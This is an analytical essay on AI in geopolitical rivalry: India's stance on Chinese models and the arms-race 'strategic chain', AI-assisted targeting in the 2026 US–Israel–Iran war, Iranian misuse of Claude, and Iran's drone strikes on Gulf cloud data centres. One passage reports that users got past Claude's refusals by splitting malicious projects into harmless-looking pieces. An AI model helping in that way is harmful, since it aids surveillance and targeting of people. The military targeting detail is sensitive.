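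India has been stricter about Chinese apps than about Chinese model weights. It banned TikTok and 58 other apps two weeks after the Galwan clash, but it appears to have no general rule against the weights. Unlike the apps, downloaded weights can be run without sending data to their owner. In January 2025, India's technology minister said that the country would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers.

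### The strategic chain

Countries usually do more than adopt a rival's best technology. The standard account of why India arms assumes that it is motivated by something like fear. *The Strategic Chain* (Einhorn and Sidhu, 2017) sets out this account. It followed a 15-month Brookings Institution project on nuclear weapons, missiles and missile defence, for which scholars and former senior officials from Pakistan, India, China and the United States met in Beijing, Doha and Washington.

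Pakistan will probably not limit its forces unless India does. India is reluctant to accept limits with Pakistan because any missile or warhead it gave up would also be unavailable against China. A treaty that left India equal to Pakistan would leave it even weaker against China, which is under no such limit, so India is waiting for China to show restraint first.

China is concerned mainly with the United States. According to the Chinese scholar Zhao Tong, in a paper that Einhorn and Sidhu summarise, Beijing fears that American missile defences, fast conventional missiles and possible cyberattacks on its nuclear forces might together eliminate its second-strike capability. China had long relied on leaving an attacker unsure whether it could destroy every Chinese warhead, and was moving towards forces that could certainly retaliate. Some of that build-up would matter to India whatever its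 intended target, because a mobile missile that can threaten the United States belongs to an arsenal that can also threaten Delhi.

Einhorn and Sidhu also describe China responding to India to some degree, India responding to Pakistan as well as to China, and the United States and China helping opposite sides in South Asia. They left Russia out of their chain to keep the project manageable.

An objection raised in their project was that ties to third countries might not be what prevents restraint between two rivals. Einhorn and Sidhu list other causes, including old conflicts, mistrust and domestic pressure. They call the chain a factor that others had not examined adequately, which is a much weaker claim than calling it the main obstacle.

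The border dispute supports the objection. Indian and Chinese patrols meet in Arunachal because the line is disputed. Deshpande adds that India recently standardised 27 places on its official maps, including one of the friction points, and that the two countries are planning rival dams. China is building a giant dam at Medog, upstream of India, and India wants its own 11,200-megawatt project partly to protect against floods or reduced flow. These disputes would continue if the United States withdrew from Asia, and so would the dispute over Kashmir. India could limit short-range missiles stationed near Pakistan while barely weakening its position against China, yet India and Pakistan have never agreed on such a limit.

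Lou gives more weight to outsiders, arguing that American support has emboldened India to take a harder line with China, while Washington's preference for India pushes Pakistan to build up its nuclear forces. This is a Chinese view, and it makes Beijing look rather passive. It also does not easily explain why India settled the last stand-offs in Ladakh in October 2024, while Washington was still courting it as a counterweight to China. But Lou usefully points out that the United States affects India directly, and not only through China, which the picture of a single chain misses.

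### The arithmetic of the chain

A simple model shows how much American restraint could achieve if the chain worked as described. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Let each state's military effort be a fixed domestic part plus half the effort of the rival ahead of it:

effort = domestic part + ½ × rival's effort

Suppose the United States starts with an effort of 100, the domestic part is 30 for each of the other three, and Washington then cuts its effort by 20.

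| State | Responds to | Effort before | Effort after | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| China | United States | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| India | China | 70 | 65 | 5 |
| Pakistan | India | 65 | 62.5 | 2.5 |

The cut halves at each step, so Pakistan's cut is an eighth of the American one. The domestic parts do not affect the size of the cuts and stay the same throughout. Even if American effort fell to zero, Pakistan's would still be 52.5, about four-fifths of its starting level.

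Restraint would spread further if states reacted more strongly to their rivals. If each state matched 80% of its rival's effort, the American cut of 20 would lead to a cut of about 10 in Pakistan. At 20%, it would lead to almost none. Adding a link back from Pakistan to India to the original case helps a little. If India also responded to half of Pakistan's effort, the Indian cut would rise from 5 to 6.7 and the Pakistani cut from 2.5 to 3.3. Restraint still fades whenever states respond only partly to the rival above them.

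Which country cuts first matters more. In the basic version, if India cut its effort by 20, Pakistan would cut by 10, four times as much as it would after an equal American cut. So a US–China understanding is a poor substitute for one between India and Pakistan, even if the chain's assumptions hold.

### Do AI programmes respond like this?

The model assumes that a rival's effort is a threat and that a state feels safer when its rival makes less effort. This is reasonable for drones and targeting software. India would probably want fewer such systems if China's army had fewer, but a US–China deal on frontier AI would not reduce the number of drones that army has.

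General-purpose AI fits the model less well. ANI reports that the Indian government wants to build domestic capability and depend less on foreign technology, goals that would apply to American suppliers as much as to Chinese ones. The government also plans to rent out its subsidised GPUs abroad, which it would be unlikely to do if it were desperate to match China. Sarvam compares its prices and scores with those of Google and OpenAI, and sells Chinese models alongside its own.

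There is some evidence that India reacted to DeepSeek. Ten days after the company released R1 in January 2025, India's technology minister announced a plan for an Indian foundation model and the first 18,693 GPUs from a programme that was already under way. R1's release made building an Indian model look more affordable and more urgent. The reaction was closer to imitation than to alarm, because India had seen that a country with limited access to the best chips could build a strong model cheaply, and wanted to do the same.

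If imitation and supply are the real connections, a Chinese pause could raise effort in India, the opposite of the effect in the table. Indian companies would stop receiving better open-weight models from China and would have more reason to train their own. Sarvam or a competitor might also see a chance to catch up. The ½ between China and India in the formula would then become negative.

The link from the United States to China is better supported. Chinese laboratories measure themselves against American ones, and American export controls have pushed Beijing to develop its own chips. But China also has domestic motives. Zhao describes a belief among China's leaders, rooted in a century of foreign invasion, that the country must not fall behind on important defence technologies, and says that China sometimes develops new nuclear technologies simply to master them. If China approaches AI the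 same way, American restraint would remove only some of its reasons to continue.

A US–China agreement could still restrain India by forbidding what it plans to do, even if India felt no safer. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token (a word or piece of a word) for each parameter the model uses at one time. Sarvam's current model uses about 10.3 billion parameters at a time, so it would stay below the limit if trained on fewer than about 16 trillion tokens. A trillion-parameter model trained on that much text could use only about 1% of its parameters at a time without exceeding the limit. Sarvam's next model would therefore very likely be illegal under the draft, while China could keep using the larger models it already had.

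## Israel and Iran: an AI-equipped military against a sanctioned AI sector

Iran cannot legally buy Nvidia chips, which India can buy by the thousand. Since June 2025 it has fought two wars against Israel and the United States, whose armed forces use AI to help choose targets. Most of this AI is military software already in service. Neither Israel nor Iran is known to be trying to build superintelligence, and the frontier models used in the conflict were commercial products that soldiers and intelligence units put to their own uses.

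### Two wars in nine months

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, its nuclear scientists and senior commanders of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that controls most of Iran's missiles. Israel said the attack was pre-emptive because Iran was "closer than ever to obtaining a nuclear weapon", according to a parliamentary briefing reprinted in Tax Research UK's *The House of Commons Library on the Iran/Israel conflict* (2025). Iran said its programme was peaceful and fired ballistic missiles at Israel. The United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and a ceasefire took effect on 24 June.

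The ceasefire lasted eight months. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran together. Their stated aims were regime change and an end to the nuclear and missile programmes, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. All three governments announced a ceasefire on 7 April, and Chatham House's *US–Iran ceasefire* (2026) predicted that it would reopen the strait.

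Pakistan mediated, and on 14 June its prime minister announced a broader memorandum. Marcus and Reynolds's *Iran-US war latest* (2026) reported that Trump signed it three days later at Versailles. The memorandum required Iran at minimum to dilute its enriched uranium and the United States to waive sanctions without ending them permanently, according to the Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The truce broke down within two weeks. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) reports that Washington blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the strait and struck back.

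A further truce in August brought no lasting agreement either, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). In early November Iran's foreign minister confirmed talks through mediators (CNA's *US signals progress in talks with Iran to avert renewed war* (2026)). Another senior official complained that Washington had not met Iran's seven conditions for reopening the strait (International Business Times' *U.S.-Iran Negotiations Hit a Snag* (2026)). By the first week of December the talks had stalled. The two sides were exchanging limited strikes, and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

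### From raw data to an approved target

The main American targeting platform is the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. Press reports say that Anthropic's language model Claude worked inside it during the 2026 war. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, by three researchers at a London defence institute, lists the tasks that such a platform supports. Put in order and simplified, they look like this:

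1. Satellites, drones, intercepted signals and old intelligence files supply the data, which the software combines on one screen.
2. Image-recognition models mark objects of interest, such as a missile launcher or a radar, and follow them as they move.
3. The system ranks the candidates and drafts possible ways to deal with each.
4. It matches a target to an available aircraft or missile and estimates the harm to civilians.
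5. A commander approves the strike, changes it or rejects it.
6. Afterwards, software helps to judge the damage from new images, and staff decide whether to strike again.

Software can do much of the work in the first four steps in seconds, but the fifth takes as long as the commander chooses. RUSI adds that several Western armed forces require only an "appropriate" degree of human involvement, which leaves them free to automate some steps more than others.

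Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, and said these cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He also promised that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He did not name the tools, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it is unclear how far the Americans relied on Maven or any other system. Like the promise Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, Cooper's would be kept even if an officer approved a target after two seconds.

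It is also unclear which steps involved Claude. A language model would be most useful for summarising intelligence reports and answering questions about them. Chatham House warns that such models will sometimes be wrong, even if they are usually right, because they work by predicting likely words.

More is known about Israel's use of military AI systems in Gaza than against Iran. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists about two of them in 2023 and 2024: the Gospel, which proposed buildings to bomb, and Lavender, which rated people by how likely they were to be militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds checking each name from Lavender. Chatham House quotes the army as saying that "information systems are merely tools for analysts".

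Lavender sorted a whole population that Israel had watched closely for years, whereas the main targets in Iran were commanders, missile launchers, air defences and known nuclear sites. After the June 2025 war, an Israeli intelligence officer said that AI had helped sift the data behind that campaign's target list. This is plausible, but it is not evidence that Israel used Lavender or the Gospel against Iran.

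### A thousand targets in a day

American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war and more than 13,000 by 9 April. Both numbers presumably come from the American military, which has an interest in a high count, and neither separates targets that software proposed from those that analysts found on their own.

RUSI's researchers call the first day's tempo "unachievable by humans alone", a stronger claim than any other in their careful article. Checking 1,000 targets at half an hour each would take 500 hours, which 63 analysts could complete in one eight-hour shift. Even if each target needed several checks, a large military could manage it. Finding the targets takes much longer, but the attackers chose the date and had months to prepare.

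If the two figures count the same things, the campaign averaged about 320 targets a day after the first day, roughly a third of the opening rate. Such a drop would be expected if planners had compiled much of the first day's list in advance, but the attackers may also have run short of good targets or weapons. Whatever the reason, the first-day total is poor evidence of how quickly AI can find new targets. RUSI does make a strong case that AI has spread through the whole American system, including less noticed uses in fuel deliveries, maintenance and translation.

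On that first day, a strike hit a girls' school next to an IRGC base in Minab, in southern Iran. Iran says at least 168 people died, most of them schoolchildren. The Trump administration blamed Iran without offering evidence and later said it was investigating. The Washington Post reported that the school was on an American target list.

RUSI's researchers think the cause was probably old data that nobody had checked properly, which they call a human error. They are also almost certain that AI tools helped with some part of the strike, such as tracking the target or choosing the weapon. Chatham House found no confirmation that AI had any role in it.

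Human and machine error are hard to separate here. If a file wrongly lists a school as part of a military base, software will rank the school as a target and match it to a missile, just as it would a barracks. The officer who approves the strike is supposed to catch the mistake, but has less time to do so as the number of targets grows. If, hypothetically, 1% of the files behind 13,000 targets were out of date, reviewers would have had 130 outdated files to catch.

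Forces with advanced targeting software can still misidentify targets. ABC News reported that an American F-16 went down over the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and that the US military preliminarily attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. Iranian drones and missiles had been in the air shortly before. Nobody has linked the incident to AI, and it resembles India's shooting down of its own helicopter in 2019.

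### Israel's companies and their American chips

Israel has a large technology industry for a country of about ten million people. Its arms makers, including Elbit Systems, Rafael and the state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries, build the drones and sensors that use much of its military AI. Many founders of civilian AI companies trained in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence branch, so skills move easily between the military and civilian sectors.

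Israeli companies also train general-purpose models, though not at the frontier. AI21 Labs, in Tel Aviv, released an open-weight model with 398 billion parameters in 2024. Israel's closest connection to superintelligence is Safe Superintelligence, an American company that set out in 2024 to build only superintelligence and opened offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Its presence shows that Israel has the researchers for such work, but the company is not an Israeli state project.

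Israel has plenty of AI talent but relatively little computing power. In 2023 Nvidia, which employs thousands of engineers in Israel, announced a supercomputer there called Israel-1 with 2,048 H100 chips, about a sixth as many H100s as India secured in the first round of its national programme. A national supercomputer planned in 2025 was to add about 4,000 newer Nvidia chips. The largest American data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

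Israel's chip engineers mostly work for foreign companies, and Israel has no factory that can make leading AI chips. It therefore depends on American hardware, and it rents foreign cloud services for government and military work. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have capped AI chip exports to most countries, including Israel. Eighteen close allies were exempt. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 before it took effect, but a future president could write another. Washington can therefore limit Israel's frontier AI without a treaty, but the targeting software Israel already runs needs far fewer chips.

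### Iran's AI sector under sanctions

Khamenei ordered a national AI strategy in 2021. It aimed to expand domestic research, reduce dependence on foreign technology and make Iran a regional technological power, according to *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), a study by the American intelligence company Recorded Future. Sanctions and isolation have held the strategy back.

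Iran's main public project is a national AI platform. The government showed a prototype in March 2025. Researchers at Sharif University of Technology, Iran's best-known engineering school, helped build the platform on open-source software. Officials said it would keep working if Iran lost its connection to the global internet. The government planned a full release for about March 2026, by which time the country was at war.

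Iran has good mathematicians and engineers, but many graduates of Sharif and similar universities leave for North America and Europe. Those who stay cannot legally buy the best chips or open accounts with the main American AI companies. The government made their work harder by shutting down the internet for 88 days from 8 January 2026, during mass protests. Israel's killing of nuclear scientists in 2025 may also have made some engineers wary of weapons work. These conditions make it very unlikely that Iran will train anything close to a frontier model, though its researchers can still do useful work.

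Small amounts of restricted hardware can still matter. The Chinese company Chang Guang used 16 Nvidia A800 chips to train software that spots military objects in satellite images. It then sold a satellite to Iran, which used it to target American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan, according to *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* (Shilov, 2026). *Nvidia Chips Trained Satellite Targeting U.S. Bases* (Political Wire, 2026) notes that the United States had placed these chips under export controls in 2023. An A800 has roughly a third of the raw speed of an H100, so the 16 chips together had about a third of the computing power that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty to stop superintelligence would let anyone keep without monitoring.

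### Open-weight models and banned accounts

No AI company can see what Iranian units do with open-weight models on their own computers. Hamdi Malik argues in the Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* (2026) that known cases of misuse therefore show only part of what Iran does with AI. He draws on Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes accounts the company banned between December 2025 and August 2026.

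Anthropic found several Iranian groups among its users:

- Two linked domestic security units used 16 accounts. One of them analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other built a browser extension that looked like a guide to prayer times and collected people's identities from social networks.
- Another user, whom Anthropic connects to Iran, profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora.
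- A third group compiled handbooks for targeting American naval forces, using public ship transponder codes, satellite-image searches and names from the captions of military photographs.

Claude refused many openly malicious requests but often helped when users broke a project into harmless-looking pieces.

Malik's inference is reasonable, since anyone who runs a model privately will not appear in a company's list of banned users, but it is hard to test. These groups chose Claude despite the monitoring and the risk of losing their work, which suggests they found it better or easier to use than the free alternatives. They will have less reason to prefer a monitored American model as open-weight models improve. In Yemen, where Iran backs the Houthi movement, a weapons cell that used Claude to write rocket guidance software had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline.

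Anthropic also banned an account that was using Claude to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. It traced the account to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. Iranian agencies used Claude too, and the American military reportedly used it to help bomb Iran. Both sides were therefore customers of the same developer, and neither controlled what the model would do or how long access would last.

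Iran relies heavily on imported technology for domestic surveillance. Authorities have had FindFace, a Russian facial-recognition system, since 2019 and very likely used it against protesters in January 2026, according to Recorded Future. Many of the cameras and much of the network equipment are Chinese.

### AI in Iranian hacking, drones and missiles

Recorded Future's main finding is that AI made Iran faster at things it already did. Hackers tied to the state used Google's Gemini to debug malicious code and invent personas their victims might trust. In one campaign, investigators found emojis in the malware's debugging text, which suggests AI helped write it, since human programmers rarely put them there. Another group built its tools quickly with AI but integrated them badly, apparently because it did not understand them well. The hackers still relied mostly on stolen passwords, fake emails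 and software that wipes disks.

Before the war Iranian commanders often advertised AI in their weapons. Recorded Future compared these claims with what was known by June 2026.

| Weapon | Iranian claim | Evidence from the 2026 war |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | AI improves several cruise and short-range types | Wartime statements praised speed and massed salvos, and did not mention AI in missiles |
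| Arash-2 drone | AI navigation; hit Israel's Ben Gurion airport on 21 March | Neither Israel nor the United States has confirmed the strike or the AI |
| Shahed drones | The new Shahed-161 uses AI for targeting | No public examination of wreckage found an AI component |
| Drone boats | Can attack a set target and return without help | One hit a tanker on 1 March, probably under remote control or on a programmed route |

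The silence about missiles matters because Iran had good reason to boast. Israel had killed the naval commander who made most of the claims, which may explain some of the silence, and investigators cannot always tell from a wrecked missile what software it ran. Iran could also obtain such technology from Russia. In June 2025 Ukraine shot down an upgraded Shahed that Russia had launched, which carried an Nvidia processor and a thermal camera for finding targets without satellite navigation. Recorded Future thinks Russia may have passed similar drones back to Iran but found no proof that Iran had used them.

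### Did Iran try to match Israel's AI?

Neither country is a serious competitor in training frontier models. Israel is well ahead in military AI, and Iran made little visible effort to catch up during the fighting. Iran responded to airstrikes by launching large numbers of missiles and cheap drones, meant to overwhelm air defences, and by closing the strait. Recorded Future traces the small boats and mines Iran used there to a naval doctrine from the late 1980s.

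This was a sensible choice for the weaker side. Targeting software helps an attacker find things that are hidden or moving, but tankers have to pass through the strait and large air bases stay where they are. Iran could threaten both without much AI, although better satellite images helped with the bases. American and Israeli software could not make the strait safe. According to ABC News, the British office that warns merchant shipping recorded six tanker incidents in the area between 4 and 6 December and classified five as attacks.

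Iran's pre-war claims suggest a race for prestige. The 2021 strategy aimed for regional leadership, and officials presented AI in weapons as a national achievement. By September 2026 they were also presenting Iran as a critic of military AI. *Iran warns AI could become apparatus of ‘invisible dictatorship’* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV, reported a warning about the use of AI in war. The two positions are in tension, though a government harmed by a weapon can sincerely object to it and still want one. There is no comparable sign that Israel chose its AI to keep up with Iran's.

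### What Tehran may do next

The war could still push Iran towards AI. Its government survived but lost its supreme leader and many commanders to enemies who located them precisely. It may conclude that it needs better ways to find enemy targets and hide its own. Recorded Future expects Iran to rebuild its missiles and drones first and to add AI where it helps, especially in targeting support and autonomous systems. Malik quotes an IRGC adviser who said in August that the force had orders to prepare for operations far from Iran.

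Iran can afford AI of this kind. A few dozen chips fit in an ordinary building, and open-weight models cost nothing to download. A frontier project would need chips that nobody may legally sell to Iran and a large, power-hungry data centre, which would be within range of Israeli aircraft. Iran struck cloud data centres in the Gulf, so its commanders know how exposed such buildings are.

Tehran might instead decide that only a nuclear weapon would have prevented the attacks. In late August Iran was still denying that it was developing one, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026), but the case for a bomb is stronger than it was before June 2025. AI would make Iran's missiles somewhat more effective, while a bomb might make another attempt at regime change too dangerous. But Israel attacked in 2025 because it thought Iran was getting close to a bomb, and the nuclear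 programme was again among the targets eight months later. Any visible move towards a weapon would invite another strike.

An Iranian bomb would also make Israel's lead in AI more dangerous. Iran would start with a few warheads, probably on mobile launchers, so its officers would feel the same pressure as Pakistan's to fire their missiles before losing them. The pressure would probably be stronger in Iran, because its enemies have spent years learning to find such launchers and have already killed one supreme leader.

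## Iran's strikes on cloud data centres in the Gulf

Iran could not match its enemies' targeting software, but it could strike some of the data centres that American companies use in the Gulf. On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third site in Bahrain. All three housed Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, nobody had used physical weapons against a public cloud before.

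Iran said it was interested in the sites' support for enemy forces, so its stated grievance was about military computing already in service. Frontier AI became an issue only in April, when an Iranian general threatened the unfinished Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi.

### An outage that outlasted the ceasefire

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate data centres with their own power and cooling. A region should survive the loss of one zone. The drones knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Fortune (2026) reported that the strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and that water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage. Three large Emirati banks, several payment firms and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, had problems.

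Many of these services soon came back online because their owners moved them elsewhere. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM, for example, switched to an AWS region outside the area and restored its missing data by hand from local copies.

The data centres took much longer to recover. Articles from early April mention an outage of more than 24 hours, but at the end of that month Amazon said that repairs would take several months and that it had stopped billing customers in the region (Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026)). On 15 September it gave up on recovering data stored only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. The Bahrain region was still effectively offline. A copy of Amazon's UAE notice on StatusGator also lists the other two UAE zones as affected,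 including the one that had kept working in March.

It is less certain that Iran meant to hit Bahrain on 1 March. AWS said a drone had struck "in close proximity" to its site, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026), and RUSI attributes the damage to debris. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed the attack was deliberate and meant "to identify the role of these centers" in enemy military and intelligence work. AWS would not comment on that claim, according to Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since a drone aimed at a building can miss it, but Iran had an obvious reason to present an accident as a success.

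RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran deliberately targeted data centres in the UAE, because Iran had been hitting other Gulf targets fairly precisely and a data centre is a large target.

### Lists of companies and a threat against Stargate

About ten days after the first strikes, Tasnim, a news agency close to the IRGC, published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, counted 29 technology facilities in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE on Iran's expanded target list, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026).

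On 11 March a missile hit a data centre in Tehran belonging to Iran's state-run Bank Sepah. The missile was apparently American or Israeli, according to an article by Dennis Murphy, a doctoral researcher, republished by Georgia Tech. Murphy relies on a single newspaper report. If that report is right, both sides were hitting data centres within two weeks of the war's start.

Drone activity disrupted the AWS region in Bahrain again in late March, according to a Reuters report cited in w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). On 31 March Iran threatened to attack American technology companies in the region. Its list of 18 firms also included the Emirati company G42, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*.

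Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* describes an attack on an Amazon site the next day. Bahrain's interior ministry acknowledged a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian strike (Republic Bharat's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes*). On 2 April Iran claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Dubai's media office denied the claim.

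In a video on 3 April, the IRGC general Ebrahim Zolfaghari threatened the "complete and utter annihilation" of Stargate UAE if the United States carried out Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

G42 is building the campus on about 19 square kilometres of desert, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. The first phase, of 200 megawatts, was due by the end of 2026, and the finished campus would use one gigawatt. The Next Web also gives an unconfirmed figure of up to 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. That figure is presumably for the finished campus, where one gigawatt would provide two kilowatts per chip. The first phase would then hold about a fifth as many.

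The April ceasefire took effect four days after the video. When the fighting resumed in July, Iran struck Bahrain again. ICTbusiness, citing dates from the conflict monitor ACLED, reports that Iranian forces hit a site at Askar on 18 and 21 July and another at Zallaq on 24 July. The Bahraini telecoms operator Batelco runs the Askar building, which hosts AWS equipment.

Around 21 July the IRGC claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, in retaliation for an American strike on Darkhovin, an unfinished nuclear power plant (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Bahrain said it had intercepted Iranian attacks but did not say what they were aimed at (The Jerusalem Post, *Iranian forces claim to strike Amazon data infrastructure sites in Bahrain*). Bloomberg later found damage at two Amazon sites in European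 satellite images, which supports Iran's claim to have hit them more than its claim to have destroyed them (reported in OODA Loop, *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*).

The United States eventually bombed an unfinished power plant, and the retaliation that Iran announced hit a cloud region that had been offline for months. This fell far short of Iran's April threat to annihilate Stargate. Perhaps Emirati air defences looked too strong, or Tehran wanted to keep its most valuable threat in reserve. It may also have thought the April threat had lapsed.

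### Why hit a cloud data centre?

RUSI offers three possible motives, which could all have applied at once. The first is to harm the Gulf states and the United States. Gulf governments have spent years attracting technology companies with cheap energy and a reputation for stability, and a burning data centre damages that reputation. American technology companies also drive much of the growth in the US stock market, so attacks on them hurt Trump's economic agenda. Shooting down the drones also uses up the Gulf states' interceptors.

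The second is to find out whether the sites do military work. Amazon has contracts with the American and Israeli armed forces, and RUSI says that AWS hosts Maven. Iran could hit a site and then watch for any change in its enemies' operations. RUSI thinks Iran very probably did not know whether these sites did any military work.

The strikes may have had little effect on US military computing. The United States requires cloud companies to keep government and military data on American soil or at its own bases unless it gives special permission, according to legal researchers whom Murphy quotes. An Air Force contractor cited by Tom's Hardware also said that sensitive workloads stay in the United States, but that the strikes might have affected some contractor data. Striking data centres would also have been a poor way to find out whether the US military relied on them, because cloud software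 can move between regions. If American operations carried on as before, Iran could not tell whether it had hit the wrong building or the work had moved elsewhere.

Disruption is the third motive. People in the Emirates who could not pay a bill or order a taxi felt the war directly.

Murphy suggests a simpler explanation, that Iran may have hit data centres because it could, since they are big, fragile and without air defences of their own. Iran fired thousands of drones and missiles at the UAE and Bahrain, and the few that reached data centres were a small share of those that got through to civilian targets, which also included airports and hotels. This is a reason for caution about Iran's motives in March, but it fits July less well, when Iran struck two sites three times in a week and published satellite pictures of the damage. Disruption doesn't explain the July strikes either, because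 there was little left to disrupt. They best fit an attempt to impose costs and be seen doing so.

No treaty specifically protects data centres, so the general laws of war apply. Under the principle of distinction, an attacker may not target a data centre that serves only civilians but may target one that an army runs. A commercial site may serve both, in which case an attacker may strike it under certain conditions. But the attacker can't tell whom a site serves, because cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers or where each one's data is stored, and computing work can move to another site before a missile arrives.

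Even an attacker with good evidence of military use must weigh the expected military advantage against harm to civilians, including lost data and failures in other services. RUSI concludes that American or Israeli workloads at the sites would not necessarily have justified the strikes. The strike in Tehran raises the same problem with an Iranian target. Bank Sepah has absorbed several banks that belonged to Iran's armed forces, but it also holds the savings of ordinary Iranians.

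### How far this resembles MAIM

The strikes look a little like the sabotage that MAIM predicts, mostly in the physical act of a hostile state attacking an American company's computers.

| | MAIM | Iran in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A rival that fears another state's AI dominance | A regional state with no frontier project |
| Facility | The data centres of a project bidding for dominance | Commercial cloud sites, plus a threat against an unfinished AI campus |
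| Purpose | To stop or delay the project | To punish the United States and its partners, and to deter further bombing |
| First move | Espionage and covert sabotage, with missiles as a late resort | Drones, on the second day of an open war |
| Effect on AI development | The project fails or slows down | No known setback to any frontier model |

Iran's threat against Stargate comes closest to MAIM, but Iran threatened the campus to put pressure on Washington. Under MAIM, developers can remove the threat by stopping work. Zolfaghari's demand had nothing to do with AI. Even if OpenAI had promised never to train another model, the campus would have been in just as much danger, because only Washington could meet the demand.

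The strikes support MAIM's claim that data centres are hard to protect. Iran needed only slow propeller-driven drones, not the hypersonic missiles that Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, points out that an attacker can take a site fully offline by knocking out some of the chillers, without reaching the server halls.

Iran's strikes are much weaker evidence about whether anyone would risk starting a war by attacking data centres. Iran was already at war, and the United States and Israel were bombing it. China would be in a very different position if it were considering attacking an American data centre in peacetime.

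The aftermath also shows that a single strike might achieve little against a determined developer. Most of Amazon's customers rebuilt their operations from backups in other regions, and a developer could store copies of a half-trained model there too. Replacing the chips would be harder, since a large training run needs many thousands of them working closely together and compute is scarce. Such a strike would probably delay a project until the developer found another cluster.

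Amazon can absorb the loss more easily than most companies. Haranas reports that the company plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mainly on infrastructure. This year it announced about $18 billion of projects in Louisiana, which is well beyond the range of Iran's Shahed drones.

Iran cannot threaten most American compute, which is in the United States. But a regional state put some of a great power's compute at risk, including a planned frontier site, in a dispute over nuclear plants and missiles. That threat would remain even if Washington and Beijing agreed on every limit to superintelligence. It also extends to anything an American company builds near another country's enemy. Kahn reports that Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, has argued that local wars could spread because armies' reliance on drones makes remote command centres and data centres worth attacking.

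### Who did it, and what did they want?

An attack works as a warning only if the victim knows who carried it out and why. For roughly the first day, Amazon said only that "objects" had caused sparks and fire. The time of the first strike is also uncertain. RUSI puts it before sunrise, but the AWS notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* puts the first impact at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, or 4:30 p.m. in Dubai.

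There was little doubt that Iran was the attacker, since it was firing at the Gulf openly and soon claimed the strikes. But it gave different reasons at different times, saying that it was investigating the sites' military role, punishing Amazon for helping American forces, and avenging Darkhovin. An American official who wanted the attacks to stop could not have told from these statements whether to move military work off AWS or to stop bombing power plants.

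The confusion would be worse if a drone of unknown origin hit a frontier training site while the United States and China were in their own crisis. Washington would have to work out whether Iran was fighting its own war or China was sabotaging an American project. The Chinese satellite that Iran used against American bases would add to suspicion of China. American officials could ask China about the attack through the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September, but they might not believe the answer. This case is hypothetical, and it is less likely because Iran usually claims its attacks.

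### What investors and Gulf governments have done

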